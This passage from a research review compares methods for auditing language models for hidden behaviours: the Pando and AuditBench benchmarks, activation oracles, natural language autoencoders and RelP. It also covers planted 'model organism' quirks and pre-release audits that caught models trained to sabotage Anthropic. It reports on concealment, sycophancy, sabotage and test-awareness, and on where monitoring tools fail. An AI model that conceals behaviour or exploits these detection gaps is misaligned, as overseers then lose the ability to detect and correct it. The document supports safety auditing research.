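The last row is a reason for some caution about RelP. When explanations were false, a simple program that tries out decision trees fitting the ten examples came within 0.2 points of RelP without access to the model's internals. The examples evidently contained more information than GPT-5.1 extracted from them, so better reasoning might have replaced much of RelP's help. However, the program had an unfair advantage because the form of the rule was built into it.

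RelP looks stronger on a second measure, whether the investigator's rule uses the right facts. When the models gave no explanations, the investigator reached an F1 of 78.4 with RelP, compared with 68.0 with the tree program and 61.6 without a tool. Much of this advantage doesn't show up in accuracy because the investigator still has to work out exact thresholds, such as how high a risk score must be. RelP's lead in accuracy was larger, about 10 points, when the investigator had only three examples and the models gave no explanations or false ones.

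To find out why most internal methods failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the score each method gave to each fact in the car scenario. RelP showed what affected the model's answer, with 56% of the variation in its scores depending on whether the rule used the fact. The logit lens mostly showed what the model had read. Only 2% of the variation in its scores depended on whether the rule used the fact, while 47% depended on which fact it was, regardless of the rule.

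### Why the two rankings differ

Black-box tools did best in AuditBench, while an internal method did best in two of Pando's three conditions. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the two benchmarks share few methods. AuditBench did not test gradient attribution, and Pando did not test steering or activation oracles. Both tested SAEs and the logit lens, which helped little except in isolated cases, such as the models that oppose AI regulation.

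The investigators also had different tasks. An attribution method like RelP explains an answer that someone has already seen. In Pando, the investigator knows that the answer is yes or no and that the cause is among ten named facts. In AuditBench, the investigator first has to find the odd behaviour. Favouritism, for example, appears only when a supposed Anthropic employee asks for feedback, so there is nothing to attribute until then. Varied prompts are a good way to trigger such behaviour.

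Training also affects how well black-box tools work. Each document-trained model in AuditBench learned from 40,000 documents about its own behaviour, which gave these tools plenty of text to draw out. Those models resemble the Pando models that explain themselves truthfully, and getting the model to talk helps in both cases. Pando's models without explanations learned only from yes-or-no answers. Black-box tools helped much less with AuditBench's conversation-trained models, which are closer to that second group.

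Pando is therefore more relevant to someone who has noticed strange decisions and wants to find their cause, while AuditBench is more relevant to someone with no particular suspicion. An investigator could also use the two approaches in sequence, first varying prompts to find a suspicious reply and then using RelP to find its cause. Neither benchmark tested that combination.

### Activation oracles and their critics

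In the first published run of AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues judged activation oracles the best of the internal tools. An oracle is usually a finetuned copy of the model under study. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a method in which the researcher writes a question containing placeholder tokens and inserts the studied model's activations at those positions, and the oracle answers in words. Anthropic's *Activation oracles* presents this as a general method that can uncover misalignment, or the secret word in a model trained to hint at a word without saying it.

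The main criticism is that an oracle may only be repeating the text. Activations contain much information about nearby words, and about 600,000 of the oracle's roughly one million training examples train it to recover those words. An oracle that outputs "the model is unsure about modular arithmetic" may just have recovered the phrase "modular arithmetic". *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a LessWrong post, calls this text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) had already found that a language model given only the text did as well as or better than such methods on some common tests of them.

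The LessWrong post describes a test to separate the two explanations. A model worked on some problems that included all the necessary information and others that lacked a key fact. The test used 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in either kind of solution. Because the words were the same, the oracle could tell the two kinds of problem apart only from the model's internal state. It gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never correctly identified what was missing.

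The same researchers compared how well an oracle and a probe could detect when a model had changed its answer to please the user without saying so. The oracle scored an AUROC of 0.60 and the probe 0.77. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two methods, but a poor one, because the researchers tested the probe on its own training data and the oracle on only 20 prompts. The oracle did better at detecting a weak steering vector, which it did before the vector visibly affected the model's text.

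*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a workshop paper on the same experiments, recommends that every evaluation include a run in which the oracle gets no activations, because an oracle is itself a capable language model and can sometimes answer from its own knowledge. When asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them.

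Text inversion is less likely to explain the AuditBench result, because the oracle pointed the investigator to AI regulation in 14 of 16 cases after reading activations from generic prompts, which presumably didn't mention that subject. The oracle's dependence on a clean model is a more important weakness for real audits. In *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe...*, oracles trained from models that already had the quirk rarely identified it. Someone auditing a model with a planted quirk can train the oracle from the clean original, but some unwanted behaviours arise early in training, so a real auditor may have no clean version to start from.

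Oracle researchers accept much of the criticism. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training data and gave the oracle activations from more layers. They describe the gain in capability as marginal, though the oracles became more pleasant to use. They also released a test suite for comparing future versions. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, addressed the lack of a confidence measure. For free-text answers, the best measure was how consistently the oracle answered when asked the same question twenty times. An investigator could use that figure to filter out the kind of noise that contributes to the tool-to-agent gap.

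One forum commenter, who likens oracles to "chain of thought monitoring, but for activations", concedes that simple prefilling mostly beats them in auditing tests. The commenter says the case for oracles has to rest on conceptual arguments, given current public evidence.

The latest comparisons are between oracles and natural language autoencoders, the Anthropic method that describes an activation in words and checks the description by rebuilding the activation from it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same activations to both. A monitor who read the autoencoder's description was somewhat better at identifying the true account of what the model was doing than one who read the oracle's answer. The oracle also did no better than the autoencoder on a task about whether the model had followed a hint. The two methods' answers shared only a minority of their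 concepts, which is worrying if both are supposed to describe the same activation.

Anthropic also tested its autoencoders in an auditing game. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes the target as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. AI Beat (2026) reports that investigators with the autoencoders identified the motivation 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those with other interpretability methods. The difference is large in relative terms, but the game had only one target, the method's inventors ran it, and investigators with the autoencoders still usually failed.

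A description in words can also be right by accident. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that each had a different planted word. The descriptions often mentioned the right word, but in one family of models, "book" also appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with other planted words. The high score for the "book" model was therefore little evidence that the method had detected the planted word. AuditBench has no similar check, since all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour and it doesn't penalise wrong guesses.

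### Are planted behaviours realistic?

Every result so far depends on models that researchers deliberately altered, usually with brief, narrow training. If that training leaves traces that natural behaviours don't, a method could outperform others by finding those traces.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same behaviours in two models with about a billion parameters using seven training recipes, to see how much the training method matters. The behaviours were harmless: eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often under every recipe. One recipe worked the behaviour into data from a late stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted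 habit might arise. The researchers also made 96 distilled models, which learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers.

Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. For the more realistic recipe, the average was 10.8%. The recipe that gave the most readable models also varied with the behaviour, base model and interpretability method. Szablewski and colleagues scored their four methods on different scales, so they can't say which is best. But their results suggest that a ranking of methods based on one recipe could easily change under another.

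Wang, Bau and Wallace give a different reason for doubt in *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026). They argue that planting a behaviour often damages the model in other ways. The 80 Pando models they tested scored 85.7% as high as the original Gemma on chat quality and 46.7% as high on how natural their written reasoning looked. Both scores recovered significantly when the researchers planted the same rules with a gentler method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

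They then ran nine interpretability tools on both sets of models. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Pando's poor result for the logit lens may therefore reflect damage to the models as well as the limits of the method. However, this evidence is a correlation from a single scenario.

Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often makes a behaviour harder to detect, while Wang and colleagues found that healthier models are easier to read with the logit lens. These findings seem to conflict, but they can both be true if narrow training leaves traces that help some methods and does damage that hinders others. In that case, lowering every method's score by the same amount would not correct for unrealistic models, because the ranking of the methods may also be wrong.

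Wang and colleagues also built models with a more realistic fault, bias in medical answers. One group of models, for example, recommends lower doses for Asian patients. They audited 163 of these models three times each, using an open model, Gemma 4 31B, as the investigator. For racial bias, honesty steering, SAE features and the Jacobian lens (the J-Lens of RepBench) all improved on plain chat. For age bias, steering lowered the average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Plain chat worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. The elicitation confounder therefore also appears in models that nobody had trained to explain themselves.

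Wang and colleagues also partly separated the tool's value from the investigator's skill by measuring how much of each model's Jacobian-lens output concerned the bias, independently of the investigator's score. This amount depended on the model's condition, but not consistently. It was higher for racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but lower for gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality.

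Their simplest remedy is to blend the trained model with the original:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

W stands for the model's weights, and q sets how much of the training to keep. In one model with age bias, keeping 80% left the bias about as strong as before while the model's other abilities moved back towards normal. At 60% or less, the bias became too weak for the test.

Training can also produce behaviour nobody intended. After the first run of AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that some models kept writing after the end of their answer and made up the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from models with the stronger training against confession. They traced the problem to a fault in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The default agent's success rate fell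 only from about 37% to 35.5%, so the fault had not distorted that figure much.

### Audits of released models

An ordinary model has no planted answer, so auditors can't score their methods on it, but they can practise first on models that have one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's usual pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an AI agent caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the others. This test does measure false alarms, but it evaluates the audit as a whole, so it can't show which tools contributed to the result. The saboteurs also hadn't been trained in concealment.

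In audits of released models, Anthropic uses internal methods together rather than testing them against each other. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes SAE features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The auditors used gradient attribution to pick out the features that influenced the model's behaviour. Pando suggests this division of labour is sensible in principle, since gradients carried the information about causes there. However, SAE features chosen by gradient did no better in Pando than no tool.

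Agreement between methods about a released model is strongest as evidence when the methods could have failed in different ways. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, notes that natural language autoencoders found signs that a model suspected it was being tested in 26% of transcripts from a coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. But the autoencoders were first trained on text in which another Claude model imagined what a model's thoughts would sound like, so some of the "inner monologue" comes from that model's imagination. If Claude is prompted to describe its thoughts, its answers might match the autoencoders' output for the same reason.

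Researchers keep proposing new ways to find hidden behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small add-on on many models with known behaviours, so that a new model fitted with it will describe its own behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) finetunes a few of a model's parameters on a small fixed dataset. This can reveal a hidden behaviour even when no one knows what triggers it. Its conclusion leaves comparison with other auditing methods to future work.
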